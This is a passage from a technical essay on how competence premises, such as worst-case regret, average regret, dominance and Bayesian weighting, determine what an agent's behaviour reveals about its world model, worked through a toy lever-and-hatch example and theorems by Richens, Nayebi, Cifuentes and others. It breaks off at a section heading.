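| Pull A with probability 5/12 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Always pulling A has by far the lowest average regret of the three policies but also the highest worst-case regret. The policy in the last row has the lowest possible worst-case regret, called the *minimax regret*. If the agent pulls A with probability *x*, its regret is (2/7)(1 − *x*) in the common worlds and 0.4*x* in the rare ones. Increasing *x* lowers the first and raises the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at *x* = 5/12, where both are 1/6.

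This calculation doesn't use the frequency of each world, so the best worst-case policy would be the same if only one world in a million were of the rare kind. The best policy does depend on the type of score. With additive regret, a wrong choice has a regret of 0.2 in either world, so the best worst-case policy is to choose by tossing a fair coin. If the premise concerns the worst-case success rate, the best policy is to pull B every time, because B succeeds half the time in every world.

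The two rules also let an observer infer different things about an agent. An agent with a worst-case regret of at most 0.2 must pull A between 30% and 50% of the time, which shows that it randomizes but not that it knows much about the levers. An agent with an average regret of at most 0.05 must pull A at least 88% of the time, so it favors the better lever in the common worlds. But an agent that always pulled A would meet this limit even if lever A never opened the hatch in the rare worlds.

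Mixing policies helps only under the worst-case rule. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) shows how to combine several agents into one whose expected reward in every environment is the weighted average of theirs. The mixture's average score over environments is therefore the weighted average of the agents' average scores, so it can't beat the best agent. But in the table, a mixture of "always A" and "always B" has a lower worst-case regret than either policy alone.

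### An adversary who moves first or second

One can also imagine an adversary who chooses the world to make the agent do badly. The harm the adversary can do depends on what each side knows when it chooses.

Under the worst-case criterion, the adversary sees the policy first, including the probability of pulling A but not the actual pull, and then picks the world in which that policy does worst. The agent can limit its regret to 1/6. If the adversary had to announce a world first, the agent would pull the better lever and have no regret.

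The adversary can do just as well by moving first if it announces only the probability of each world and keeps the actual world secret. If it chooses the rare world with probability 5/12, always pulling A has an average regret of 0.4 × 5/12 = 1/6, and always pulling B has an average regret of (2/7) × 7/12 = 1/6. Every mixture of the two therefore has the same average regret. The minimax theorem guarantees that moving first does not disadvantage the adversary in finite problems where both sides may randomize. The worst-case criterion is therefore equivalent to an average over the distribution that is least favorable to the agent.

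An adversary is stronger if it can pick the world after seeing the agent's random choice. Randomizing then no longer helps the agent, so its best policy is to pull B every time, for a regret of 2/7. A premise that mentions an adversary should therefore specify what the adversary sees. It should also specify how hard the adversary can search. For example, people who train a program to beat a particular Go program see how their opponent plays but may still miss its worst weakness.

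### Worst-case bounds that no agent can meet

A premise requiring regret of at most 0.1 in every world would exclude all agents in the example, since the lowest possible worst-case regret is 1/6.

The problem arises whenever a class contains two worlds that look the same to the agent but require opposite choices. If the wrong choice has regret *a* in one world and *b* in the other, no policy that makes a single choice can have a worst-case regret below *ab*/(*a* + *b*). This bound is 1/6 when *a* = 2/7 and *b* = 0.4, and 1/2 when the wrong choice loses everything in both worlds.

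Researchers have found the same limit of one half in more general settings. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) considers an agent that doesn't know which of several reward functions is the true one. In an example with two states, one reward function rewards the first state and the other rewards the second. The agent can do no better than alternate between the two states, which loses half of the achievable reward whichever function is true.

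*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) considers agents whose reward signal may be faulty. For example, a lamp that normally lights up when a hatch is open may have been wired to light up when the hatch is jammed. If every kind of fault is possible, each world has a twin in which the true rewards are reversed but the agent observes the same signal. The agent behaves the same way in both, so whatever it gains in one world it loses in the other. The worst-case regret of any policy is therefore at least half that of the worst policy.

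An author who wants a worst-case premise should therefore look for such twins first. Removing one of them from the class may make the bound achievable, though the theorem then no longer covers agents that are competent only in the removed world. Another remedy is to let the agent observe more or try the levers first, so that it can tell the twins apart.

### When nothing is dominated

The most permissive of the four rules requires only that the policy be *undominated* (also called *Pareto optimal* or *admissible*), meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every world and better in at least one. The rule doesn't require a distribution over worlds or a worst case, and violating it seems hard to defend. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, which describes an idealized agent called AIXI, treats Pareto optimality as necessary for an agent that aims to be optimal.

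In the lever worlds, the rule excludes nothing. Pulling A more often helps in the common worlds and hurts in the rare ones, so all mixtures of A and B are undominated. But if we add a lever C that opens the hatch 59% of the time in the common worlds and 39% in the rare ones, the rule excludes any agent that pulls C. Neither A nor B alone is better than C in both kinds of world, but tossing a coin between them opens the hatch 60% of the time in the common worlds and 40% in the rare ones.

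Dominance can also exclude a policy that looks sensible. *Bayes with No Shame* (Polson and Zantedeschi, 2026) discusses predicting the next outcome of a repeated trial by the frequency so far. After three pulls of A and three openings, this rule predicts with certainty that the hatch will open again. Under *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability a predictor gave to the actual outcome, its loss would be infinite if the hatch jammed. A rule that adds half an opening and half a jam to the counts predicts an opening with probability 3.5/4, or 87.5%. Its expected loss is finite and lower than the frequency rule's for every success probability strictly between 0 and 1.

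These examples involve few worlds. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that every policy is Pareto optimal if the class contains all computable environments.

The proof constructs a "buddy environment" for any policy that a rival might dominate. Suppose the policy always pulls B, and the rival also starts by pulling B but switches to A on the fourth pull. The buddy environment produces the same first three results for both. If the agent pulls B on the fourth pull, it receives the maximum reward forever, and if it pulls anything else, it receives nothing forever. The rival does worse here, so it doesn't dominate the policy. A program for this environment has to store only a short history and one action, so the environment is computable even if the policy is not.

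The criterion still fails if we require environments to be communicating, meaning that the agent can reach every state from every other. This condition rules out environments with permanent rewards and punishments. But if later rewards count for less than earlier ones, adding a very small chance of returning to the start from either outcome makes the environment communicating, and the rival still does worse in it. The criterion fails because the class is so large that, for any choice, some environment rewards it. Every policy, including a stuck heater's, would satisfy a premise with this criterion and this class.

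### When the average depends on the weights

An average-case premise avoids this problem because an environment that rewards a strange choice may have very little weight. But the premise then depends on the weights. In the lever worlds, always pulling A has the lowest average regret as long as the rare worlds' total weight is below 5/12. Raising that weight from 5% to 95% would increase the average regret of always pulling A from 0.02 to 0.38.

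When the class of environments is finite, one can weight them all equally. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* notes that this is impossible for an infinite class and suggests weighting environments by something like the length of their descriptions. It adds that the distribution should be one that an agent could reasonably anticipate.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had used such weights in 2007 to define a measure of intelligence. It scores a policy π by

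Υ(π) = Σ *w*(*e*) *V*(π, *e*),

where *V*(π, *e*) is the policy's discounted reward in environment *e*, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The weight *w*(*e*) is larger for environments that a shorter program can simulate. Since program length depends on the programming language, so do the weights. In many uses of program length the choice of language changes a result only by a constant, but Leike and Hutter showed that here it can reverse the ranking.

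AIXI has the highest possible score when the measure uses the same weights as AIXI does. Leike and Hutter construct an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and every other action leads to the maximum reward. They then choose a language that gives this environment nearly all the weight, so AIXI's score is close to 0 while the best score is close to 1. For any computable policy, including doing nothing, there is also a language in which its score is as close to the maximum as one likes.

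Leike and Hutter regard such languages as unnatural, so the result doesn't mean that every weighting is equally sensible. But it is hard to define which languages are natural. One could require that programs translate between the chosen language and a reference language without becoming much longer, but then the reference language has to be chosen. The problem is smaller for a short list of ordinary tasks, because people can publish the weights and check how much the result changes with other plausible weights.

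Leike and Hutter also review criteria that depend on neither a prior nor dominance. The only one they find both achievable and nontrivial for all computable environments is *weak asymptotic optimality*. It requires the time-averaged gap between the agent's expected future reward and the best achievable from its present position to shrink to zero. An agent can satisfy this by walking into a trap. No policy can do much better from inside the trap, so the gap is small even though the agent has lost almost everything by entering.

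### Why uniform weights can make all agents equal

Weighting all worlds equally can make an average-case premise useless. Suppose an agent pulls lever A or lever B three times, and exactly one lever works each time. The eight possible worlds, from "A, A, A" to "B, B, B", are equally likely. Before each pull, A will work in half of the worlds that are still possible, and B will work in the other half. So every policy that doesn't randomize makes no mistakes in one world, one mistake in three worlds, two in three worlds and three in one. A policy that uses past results does no better on average than "always pull A".

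This is a *no-free-lunch theorem*. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) states the version for learning to predict yes-or-no outcomes, in which every learning algorithm has an expected error of 1/2 if all learning situations are equally likely. If a premise uses such a distribution, either all agents pass or none do.

The result requires a very disorderly class of worlds. If only "A, A, A" and "B, B, B" are possible, an agent that repeats whatever worked averages half a mistake, while one that always pulls A averages one and a half. Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* gives the exact condition for equally weighted optimization problems. All algorithms have the same average performance over a finite set of problems if and only if reshuffling which option has which value always produces a problem in the set. Very few sets have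 this property, and the problem classes that matter in practice are unlikely to.

The word "uniform" can also describe different priors. In the three-pull example, all sequences of results are equally likely. If instead all values of *p* between 0 and 1 are equally likely, and *p* stays the same from pull to pull, seeing lever A open the hatch once raises the chance that it will do so next time from 1/2 to 2/3. Agents that use past results then do better, so the no-free-lunch theorem doesn't apply to the uniform prior over transition probabilities that Harwood and colleagues used.

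A premise that uses unequal weights also needs an argument that the chosen distribution fits the worlds the agent will meet. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) shows that an algorithm that does better than another under some distributions must do correspondingly worse under the rest, so unequal weights alone don't justify the premise.

### Acting as if Bayesian

Abraham Wald proved the first *complete class theorems*, which connect undominated policies to averages. When there are finitely many worlds and actions, the theorem is that every undominated policy has the lowest possible average regret for some assignment of probabilities to the worlds. Such a policy is *Bayes-optimal* for those probabilities, which are called its *prior*.

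*Complete Class*, a post on the foundations of decision theory, gives a geometric proof. Each policy is a point, with its regret in the common worlds on the horizontal axis and its regret in the rare worlds on the vertical axis. "Always A" is at (0, 0.4), "always B" is at (0.29, 0), and the mixtures of the two form the line segment between them. Adding lever C at (0.16, 0.22) turns the segment into a triangle.

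In general, allowing mixtures makes the set of points convex, which means that it has no dents or holes. A policy is undominated if no point of the set lies to its lower left. One can then draw a straight line that touches the set at this policy and has the whole set on its upper right side. The slope of the line gives the prior. All points on the segment from "always A" to "always B" satisfy

(7/12) × (regret in common worlds) + (5/12) × (regret in rare worlds) = 1/6,

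and no policy has a smaller weighted sum. Pulling A with probability 5/12 is therefore Bayes-optimal for a prior that gives the rare worlds a probability of 5/12. This is the adversary's least favorable distribution.

The converse requires the prior to give every world a positive probability, a condition that Polson and Zantedeschi emphasize. Suppose a lever D opens the hatch 70% of the time in the common worlds and 10% in the rare ones. Under a prior that gives the rare worlds no weight, pulling D is as good as pulling A, although A dominates D. With infinitely many worlds, some undominated policies may be only limits of Bayes-optimal ones. *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (2016) notes that Wald needed strong continuity assumptions to prove his results.

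A competent agent can satisfy the theorem without containing a prior or calculating with one. The policy "always pull A" is Bayes-optimal for every prior that gives the rare worlds a probability of at most 5/12, and a machine that can only pull A follows this policy but contains no probabilities. The observer who draws the line supplies the prior, and usually many different priors would work. *Some Existing Selection Theorems* accordingly describes the link between such results and an agent's actual implementation as "behavioral equivalence".

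The theorem also assumes a utility function rather than deriving the agent's goals from its behavior, as *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* points out. For very large classes of environments, even the behavioral claim rules out almost no behavior. Leike and Hutter's result about languages implies that any computable policy is nearly Bayes-optimal for some prior over all computable environments.

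### From average regret to average model error

An average-case premise can support a stronger conclusion if the tests are specific enough. Nayebi's Theorem 1 uses the same bets on "at most *k*" or "more than *k*" successes in *N* tries as the worst-case theorem of Richens and colleagues. The tests cover every combination of state, action and next state, and every *k* from 0 to *N*, all weighted equally. The premise is that the agent's normalized regret, averaged over all these tests, is at most δ̄.

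Because the agent may randomize, the observer uses its betting probabilities instead of looking for a single switching point. For each transition, the observer adds up the probabilities of betting on "more than *k*" over all values of *k*, subtracts 1/2 and divides by *N*. For an optimal agent, *p* = 0.7 and *N* = 20 give 13.5/20 = 0.675.

Theorem 1 states that for any margin γ between 0 and 1/2, the average error of these estimates over all transitions is at most

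2*t* × (average of √(*P*(1 − *P*)/*N*)) + δ̄/*c*(γ) + a remainder of order 1/*N*,

where *P* is the true transition probability, and *t* and *c*(γ) are the functions of γ from Nayebi's limits on near-ties and wrong choices. The first part covers the bets that are nearly even, the second covers mistakes on clear-cut bets, and the remainder covers rounding. Whoever applies the theorem can choose γ to make the total as small as possible.

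These bets automatically include clear-cut tests with different right answers. For lever A, "more than" is clearly right when *k* is small and "at most" when *k* is large. If a set of tests contained only values of *k* from 17 to 20, an agent that always bet "at most" would have no regret, and the observer would learn very little about *p*.

For more general tests, including those in which the agent doesn't see the full state, Nayebi therefore adds a *non-degeneracy condition*. At least a share η > 0 of the tests must concern an event with a probability of at least 1/2 + γ, and at least the same share must concern one with a probability of at most 1/2 − γ. An agent that always bets the same way is then clearly wrong on at least a share η of the tests, so its average regret is at least η*c*(γ). The condition is therefore useful only if the premise's tolerance for average regret is small enough.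 With η = 0.1 and γ = 0.1, the agent's average regret is at least about 0.033, so a tolerance of 0.01 excludes it, while a tolerance of 0.05 might not.

A bound on average regret also limits how often an agent can be wrong. If at least 20% of the tests have a margin of 0.1 or more and the average regret is at most 0.01, the agent bets on the wrong side of those tests at most 15% of the time on average.

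### Comparing the two theorems

Both theorems assume a fully observed, finite, stationary and communicating environment, and both recover transition probabilities from bets. They differ in the following ways.

| | Richens and colleagues | Nayebi |
|---|---|---|
| What the regret limit covers | Every goal up to a given depth | The average over all the bets |
| Whether the agent may randomize | No | Yes |
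| How the observer estimates *p* | From the agent's first switch | From all its answers together |
| What the error limit covers | Each transition | The average over all transitions |
| Effect of longer bets on the limit | Falls to zero for any δ below 1 | Falls to δ̄ at best |

The last row shows that, in the average-case theorem, depth can't make up for poor performance. An agent that believes *p* = 0.5 when it is 0.7 is wrong on about a fifth of the bets about lever A, however long they are. Under a worst-case premise, sufficiently long bets would exclude this agent because its regret on some of them would exceed the limit, but an average-case premise can still admit it.

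Such an agent can even have excellent average scores in a small environment. The lever world has 18 combinations of state, action and next state, and 14 of them always or never happen, such as a jammed hatch returning to Ready. With *p* = 0.7, *q* = 0.5 and 20 tries per bet, there are 378 bets. Suppose the agent believes that *p* = 0.5 and is right about everything else. It makes eight wrong bets, four about openings and four about jams. Its average regret is only 0.015 and the average error of the recovered probabilities is about 0.04, but its worst-case regret is 0.95 and it is badly wrong about one of the world's two levers.

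The average-case theorem tolerates isolated mistakes better than worst-case theorems do. If an otherwise optimal agent wrongly bets on "at most" at *k* = 5, its regret on that bet is almost 1, so it fails nearly every worst-case premise. But Nayebi's estimate of *p* only falls from 0.675 to 0.625. A real agent that faces many different goals will almost certainly make some mistakes like this, so a worst-case premise over a large class of goals may not hold for any agent that is ever built.

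### How rare a case an average can ignore

If the average regret is at most δ̄, the average regret on any group of cases with a total weight of *s* can be as high as δ̄/*s*. For the rare lever worlds this is 0.02/0.05 = 0.4, which is the regret of always pulling A. On groups with a weight of 2% or less, the agent could always fail, with a regret of 1. Nayebi's results about memory weaken in the same way. If the tests fall into separate blocks, the limit on how much the agent may have forgotten about a block is inversely proportional to the block's weight.

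This may be acceptable when the conclusion is about what the agent usually knows, but it is a serious gap when the conclusion is that the agent understands accidents, which are rare by design. The worst-case theorem only partly closes this gap, because it also allows an agent to be ignorant of sufficiently rare events.

For a finite list of *M* equally weighted tests, an average-case premise implies a worst-case one, since no single test can have a regret above *M* times the average regret δ̄. But this bound grows with *M*, so ensuring a regret of at most 0.3 on each of the 378 bets would require an average below 0.0008.

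It is often a better compromise to average regret within groups, such as the bets about one transition, and require every group to pass. This gives a guarantee for every transition and still allows the agent an occasional mistake. The proof of Nayebi's Theorem 1 already works this way, because it first bounds the error for one transition using only the average regret on the bets about that transition. The agent that is wrong about lever A has an average regret of about 0.14 on the bets about how often A opens the hatch, so a limit of 0.05 for each transition would exclude it. With 1,000 tries per bet and an average regret of at most 0.01 on that group, the observer could recover *p* = 0.7 with an error of at most about 0.07.

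## Deciding what the agent observes and whether it may randomize

In the worst-case theorem about bets, the agent sees whether the hatch is Ready, Open or Jammed, and an observer learns its answer from a single pull of a lever. Real agents often see only part of their surroundings, and many choose actions at random according to learned probabilities. For simplicity, Richens and colleagues assume that the agent sees the full state and that its policy is *deterministic*, meaning that the same history and goal always lead to the same action. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) keep both assumptions in *World Models in Pieces*, which presents a later version of the theorem that certifies one transition at a time.

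The proof uses these assumptions at different steps. A deterministic agent that pulls A has committed fully to A's side of the bet, so the regret bound limits how unlikely that side can be. If the agent may randomize, one pull of A shows only that A had some chance of being chosen. Seeing the state matters after this first pull, when the agent has to keep returning to Ready and pulling A. To calculate the best achievable success probability, Richens and colleagues use a policy that chooses actions based on the current state to reach Ready. An agent that can't tell the states apart can't follow this policy.

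Cifuentes gives an example of how the two assumptions interact. A world has three states, and the first two look the same to the agent. To reach the third, the agent must take one action in the first state and a different action in the second. A deterministic policy that responds only to the latest observation takes the same action in both and never reaches the third state, while a policy that picks actions at random reaches it with probability 1. An agent that remembers its past actions could also reach it by alternating. If states can look alike, a premise that forbids randomizing may therefore exclude the best memoryless policies.

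### Agents that randomize

Cifuentes's Theorem 2 covers agents that randomize but still see the full state. The observer now uses the probability of each first action instead of a single pull. For bets on *N* pulls of lever A, the observer finds the highest *k* at which the agent is at least as likely to bet on "more than *k*" openings as on "at most *k*", and divides it by *N*. If the agent's regret is at most δ on every goal up to depth 2*N* + 1, and δ is below one half, the error of this estimate is at most

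√(2*p*(1 − *p*)*L*/*N*) + 2*L*/(3*N*) + 1/*N*,  where *L* = ln(2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)).

The proof works because a regret bound limits how often the agent can choose the worse side. Once the better side's success probability exceeds 1/(2(1 − δ)), which is about 0.71 for δ = 0.3, the agent must choose that side more than half the time. With *p* = 0.7 and 20 pulls, the hatch has a 77% chance of opening more than 12 times and a 76% chance of opening at most 15 times, so the agent must favor the better side at *k* = 12 and *k* = 15. At *k* = 13 and *k* = 14, it may favor either side. The observer's estimate is therefore 0.60, 0.65 or 0.70.

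The formula allows an error of 0.25 here, compared with 0.12 for a deterministic agent with the same regret. To guarantee an error of at most 0.01, the observer needs bets on about 5,600 pulls instead of 3,000.

For these bets, δ must be below one half. Exactly one side of each bet comes true if the agent completes the pulls, so an agent that chooses a side by tossing a fair coin succeeds half the time. No agent can succeed with probability above 1, so the coin-tosser's normalized regret is at most 0.5. It therefore satisfies a premise with δ = 0.5 on every bet, and its betting probabilities are the same for every value of *p*. Nayebi's method of adding up betting probabilities would give an estimate of exactly 0.5 for every transition, even one that never happens.

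A deterministic agent with δ = 0.5 can't hedge in this way. It must pick one side of each bet, and the regret bound allows only sides with at least a one-third chance of coming true. With *p* = 0.7 and 20 pulls, such an agent must switch at 13, 14 or 15, so the estimate falls between 0.65 and 0.75. The result that deeper goals can make up for any δ below 1 therefore depends on the ban on randomizing.

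Cifuentes notes that the limit of one half comes from using bets with two sides. Bets with more sides would make guessing less successful. Suppose the agent must say whether 1,000 pulls will produce 0–250, 251–500, 501–750 or 751–1,000 openings. For *p* = 0.7 the third range is almost certain, and an agent that guesses has regret of about 0.75. A premise with δ = 0.5 would exclude that agent.

Randomizing also makes the observer's work harder. With δ = 0.3, the agent may choose the worse side at *k* = 12 up to 43% of the time. An observer who sees only its actions would then need about 120 answers to that one question to be 95% sure that the majority is on the better side. The agent must also give all these answers from the same starting point, which is easy to arrange with a program the observer can copy but not with an agent that remembers earlier questions.

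Cifuentes compares randomized agents to randomized tests for prime numbers, which rely on simpler mathematics than the known efficient deterministic test. The comparison is only partly apt, because repeating a randomized test makes its errors extremely rare, whereas an agent that tosses a coin fails half its bets. Random choices can replace knowledge in these bets only to the extent that the premise allows failure.

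### A blindfolded agent that must know the odds

An environment is *partially observable* if the agent receives observations that depend on the state but may not identify it. Cifuentes's Theorem 3 extends the result about randomized agents to such environments with the same error bound, even if every state produces the same observation. If an agent meets the regret bound on all the goals, its policy must encode *p* and *q* even if the agent never finds out whether the hatch is open.

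This is possible because an agent can move at random after its first pull and still be optimal. Since the environment is finite and communicating, the agent will eventually pull A from Ready 20 times, and each of these pulls opens the hatch with probability *p*, whether or not the agent observes the result. The number of openings therefore has the same binomial distribution as for an agent that sees everything, and the best achievable success probability on each side is also the same. The agent must still know which side is more likely to get its first pull right.

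Three features of the premise together produce this result. The goals concern hidden states, so the agent can succeed without knowing that it has. There is no penalty for taking longer, so the agent can wander. And wandering is as good as any other way of completing the pulls, so being unable to see the hidden states doesn't lower the best achievable score.

The theorem doesn't explain how a blindfolded agent could learn *p*. The agent can't learn it from its own observations, so someone would have to build it in or train the agent with feedback on whether it succeeded. That feedback carries information about states the agent can't see while acting. The theorem describes what a competent agent's policy must encode, but gives little reason to expect a blindfolded agent to be competent.

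### Goals about states and goals about observations

Cifuentes suggests avoiding the odd conclusion by stating goals in terms of observations. If every observation is a blank, the agent can achieve a goal such as "see at least 15 blanks in 20 pulls" with certainty, and no goal about observations depends on *p* or *q*, so an optimal agent doesn't need to know either number and an observer can't recover them. Cifuentes leaves open which transitions an observer can recover when the observations are informative but incomplete.

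A faulty indicator light can make two different worlds look the same to an agent. Suppose the agent can tell when the hatch is Ready, but otherwise sees only a light, which is green 90% of the time when the hatch is open and 10% of the time when it is jammed. With *p* = 0.7, pulling A turns the light green with probability 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66. With *q* = 0.5, pulling B turns it green with probability 0.5. Consider a second world in which the light is always right, and A and B open the hatch with probabilities 0.66 and 0.5. Every series of pulls produces the same observations with the same probabilities in both worlds, so no amount of experience would let the agent tell them apart.

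If the goals are about the light, the best policy is the same in both worlds. Competence then reveals the 0.66 but not what it consists of, so only an observer who knows how reliable the light is can calculate *p*.

If the goals are about the hatch, an agent may have to act differently in two worlds that look the same. In 1,000 pulls of A, the hatch opens more than 680 times with probability about 91% in the first world and 9% in the second. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in can't keep its regret on this bet below about 0.45 in both. So when goals are about hidden states, it may be possible to satisfy the premise in each environment with an agent fitted to that environment, but not with a single agent across the whole class. Goals about observations avoid this conflict, but the conclusion then covers only what the agent can observe.

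### When delay has a cost

Cifuentes also points out that the theorem about hidden states may fail if the agent loses something by being slow. In the lever world, 20 pulls of A from Ready take at least 40 steps, counting the first pull and the returns to Ready. With a deadline of 40 steps, an agent has to pull A every time the hatch is Ready, and an agent that moves at random pulls A all 20 times in about one of every million tries.

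A blindfolded agent can still meet this deadline by always pulling A, because either lever returns the hatch to Ready. Suppose instead that, after the first pull, an open hatch needs lever A to return to Ready, a jammed hatch needs lever B, and the wrong lever does nothing. The agent now has to guess the result of each pull before making the next, and one wrong guess makes it miss the deadline. If *p* is above one half, it is most likely to complete the pulls by treating the hatch as open every time. This works only if the first 19 pulls all open the hatch, so the agent should bet on many openings.

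For every *p* above about 0.62, the best policy is to bet on "more than *k*" for all *k* up to 19. The observer can tell from these bets that *p* is in this range, but not whether it is 0.7 or 0.99. A deadline makes the goals more realistic because the agent has to find its way quickly, but the agent's choice then no longer depends only on the probability that the observer wants to measure.

Even when the agent sees everything, discounting for delay can distort the estimate. Suppose clearing a jam takes ten steps instead of one and each step reduces the value of success by 2%. Every jam then multiplies that value by an extra 0.98⁹, or about 0.83. An agent that maximizes the value of success will bet roughly as if *p* were 0.7/(0.7 + 0.3 × 0.83), or about 0.74. An observer who knows the discount and the delay can correct for this, but one who doesn't will attribute the agent's preference for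 quick outcomes to a belief that the hatch opens more often.

### Betting on future observations

Nayebi avoids goals about hidden states by defining competence through predictions of what the agent will observe. A *test* consists of a fixed series of actions and a set of possible observation sequences. After some history, the agent reports whether the observations will fall in the set before the actions take place. The report doesn't affect the environment, and the agent doesn't choose the actions, so success depends only on prediction.

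Suppose that in a share *s* of cases, each a test posed after some history, the margin is at least γ. By Nayebi's Theorem 2, an agent with an average regret of at most δ̄ bets on the wrong side in these cases with an average probability of at most

δ̄/(*s* × *c*(γ)),  with *c*(γ) as before.

To bet this well, the agent must remember the parts of its history that the predictions depend on. But the theorem only guarantees that the agent usually knows which outcome is more likely, not how likely it is.

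Nayebi's Proposition 1 shows that even perfect answers to these even-odds bets may not determine the probabilities. In a version of the example with a hatch, the hatch is hidden under a cover. It is permanently open with probability *r* and permanently jammed otherwise. The first pull of any lever removes the cover, and later pulls do nothing. Before pulling any lever, the agent bets on what it will see.

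| What the agent may see | Probability if *r* = 0.7 | Probability if *r* = 0.9 | Better bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| An open hatch every time | 0.7 | 0.9 | Yes |
| A jammed hatch every time | 0.3 | 0.1 | No |
| The same result every time | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Both results at least once | 0 | 0 | No |

Any other set of observations has one of the same four probabilities, because the only possible sequences are "always open" and "always jammed". The better bet is "yes" if the set includes "always open" and "no" if it doesn't. This rule holds for every *r* above one half, so an optimal agent gives the same answers in the two worlds.

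Counting openings doesn't help when the hatch is fixed, because 20 looks show either 20 openings or none. Every bet on "more than *k*" openings, for *k* from 0 to 19, therefore has the same probability, *r*. In the ordinary lever world, each pull gives a fresh result, so bets on more than 12, 13 or 14 openings have different probabilities, and the point where these probabilities cross one half reveals *p*.

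The bets against lotteries solve this problem by comparing the event with known odds other than one half. A lottery that wins 80% of the time distinguishes the two worlds, since an optimal agent prefers the lottery if *r* = 0.7 and the hatch if *r* = 0.9. With ten lotteries that win 5%, 15%, and so on up to 95% of the time, the agent prefers the hatch to seven of them if *r* = 0.7 and to nine if *r* = 0.9, so the share of lotteries it rejects equals *r* in both worlds.

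Theorem 3 extends this to agents that make mistakes. An agent that treats a probability of 0.7 as 0.8 chooses wrongly only against the 75% lottery, where it loses 0.05, or 0.005 on average over the ten lotteries. In general, an error of *e* in the estimate leads to an average loss of roughly *e*²/2, because a larger error causes more wrong choices and larger losses from them. Low average regret therefore implies a small error, which gives the earlier bound on the squared error. With a single lottery at even odds, the observer again learns only whether the probability is above or below one half.

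Theorem 3 applies to any history and test, without assumptions about how the environment changes. Nayebi suggests it could be useful for frontier AI agents in open-ended settings. However, these bets are even closer than the counting bets to asking the agent for a probability, so the premise is better suited to a system that people already use for forecasts than to one known only to be good at getting things done.

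### From separate predictions to a rule for updating them

Theorem 3 gives the observer one probability at a time, while Nayebi's Theorem 4 recovers a compact rule for calculating the others. It assumes that a finite list of *d* core tests summarizes everything relevant about the past, and that each action-observation pair has a fixed matrix that turns the present predictions into the probabilities of getting that observation and then passing each core test. The observer finds *d* histories whose predictions are linearly independent, offers lottery bets on the core tests and their one-step extensions after each history, and solves for the matrices.

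In the lever world, Open and Jammed have the same future, so two core tests are enough, such as "pull A and see Open" and "pull A and see Ready". With two levers and three possible observations, there are 12 extended tests. The observer needs the probabilities of all 14 tests after two histories, one ending in Ready and one in Open, or 28 probabilities in total. Solving for the matrices can magnify errors. For *p* = 0.7 and ten lotteries per test, the theorem's condition for solving reliably holds only if the average regret is below 0.1%. Histories with nearly the same predictions would make the condition even stricter.

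Nayebi expects the assumptions to hold mainly in restricted settings with a finite set of workflows that someone can reset.

### Environments that can be reset

Resets can also make a one-off event repeatable. If someone restores the covered hatch's starting conditions and settles again whether it is open before each episode, a goal can concern how often it is open in 20 episodes. The chance that it is open more than 15 times is about 96% if *r* = 0.9 and 24% if *r* = 0.7, so an optimal agent bets differently in the two worlds, even without a lottery.

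In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav use resets to extend the theorem of Richens and colleagues to partially observable environments (called POMDPs when they include rewards). With resets, an observer can regenerate a history and test the agent on it repeatedly. They show that any agent optimal on a rich enough class of goals must encode a predictive model of the observations. This is a weaker conclusion than that the hidden transitions can be recovered.

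Regenerating a long history exactly may take very many resets. Goyal and Yadav therefore also accept histories that lead to nearly the same *belief state*, meaning the probabilities one should assign to the hidden states given the past. This adds a small, bounded error and reduces the number of samples exponentially. For example, suppose the agent doesn't know whether lever A opens the hatch 70% or 50% of the time, and the history to regenerate contains seven openings in ten pulls. If the true figure is 70%, the exact order recurs about once in 450 episodes, while seven openings in any order occur in more than a quarter of them. The order doesn't affect what the agent should believe about the lever, so all these histories lead to the same belief state.

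Like the communicating condition, resets make trials repeatable. They also allow events that are irreversible within an episode, such as permanent jams, as long as someone can undo them afterward. Resets suit games and simulations better than an agent that acts in the world only once.

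## Deciding whether the agent is told its environment or must learn it

An agent that has only one run in an unknown environment has to learn about it while acting, and its early mistakes count. Most of the theorems so far avoid this problem, either because the agent already fits its environment or because someone tells it what has changed. A competence premise has to state whether the agent is told its environment or must learn it, because a regret bound that is easy to meet for an informed agent may be impossible for one that has to learn.

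### Three agents at the same levers

Suppose lever B opens the hatch half the time, and lever A opens it with probability *p*, which is either 0.7 or 0.3. An agent gets 100 pulls from Ready and tries to open the hatch as often as possible. The best agent that knows *p* averages 70 openings if *p* = 0.7 and 50 if *p* = 0.3.

A *fitted* agent always pulls A, which is right for *p* = 0.7. An *informed* agent is told *p* before it starts, while a *learner* has to find it out by pulling.

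| Agent | Regret if *p* = 0.7 | Regret if *p* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted: always pulls A | 0 | 40% |
| Informed: pulls the better lever | 0 | 0 |
| Learner: tries A nine times, then follows the majority | 2.6% | 7.2% |
| Learner: pulls A until jams lead openings by four, then pulls B | 0.9% | 4.0% |

After nine tries, the agent picks the wrong lever 9.9% of the time, whether *p* is 0.7 or 0.3. It then loses 0.2 openings on each of the remaining 91 pulls, so the average loss from picking wrongly is 0.099 × 91 × 0.2, or about 1.8 openings. If *p* = 0.7, this is the only loss. If *p* = 0.3, the agent loses another 1.8 openings during the nine tries.

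The rule in the last row does better in both worlds because it stops early when the evidence is clear. If *p* = 0.7, jams have only a 3.4% chance of ever leading by four, and if *p* = 0.3, they take ten pulls on average to get that far ahead.

No learner can match the informed agent. To keep its regret to 1% when *p* = 0.3, an agent can pull A only 2.5 times on average, which is too few to learn reliably that A is the better lever when *p* = 0.7. A premise that allows only 1% regret in both worlds, compared with an agent that knows *p*, would therefore exclude every learner. To include learners, the premise would have to allow more regret, give the agent more pulls, or compare the agent with the best possible learner.

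An observer can give the informed agent any value of *p* and see what it would do. The learner's first pull is the same in both worlds, so the observer can learn about *p* only from how the learner's behavior changes with experience.

### A sense organ outside the world

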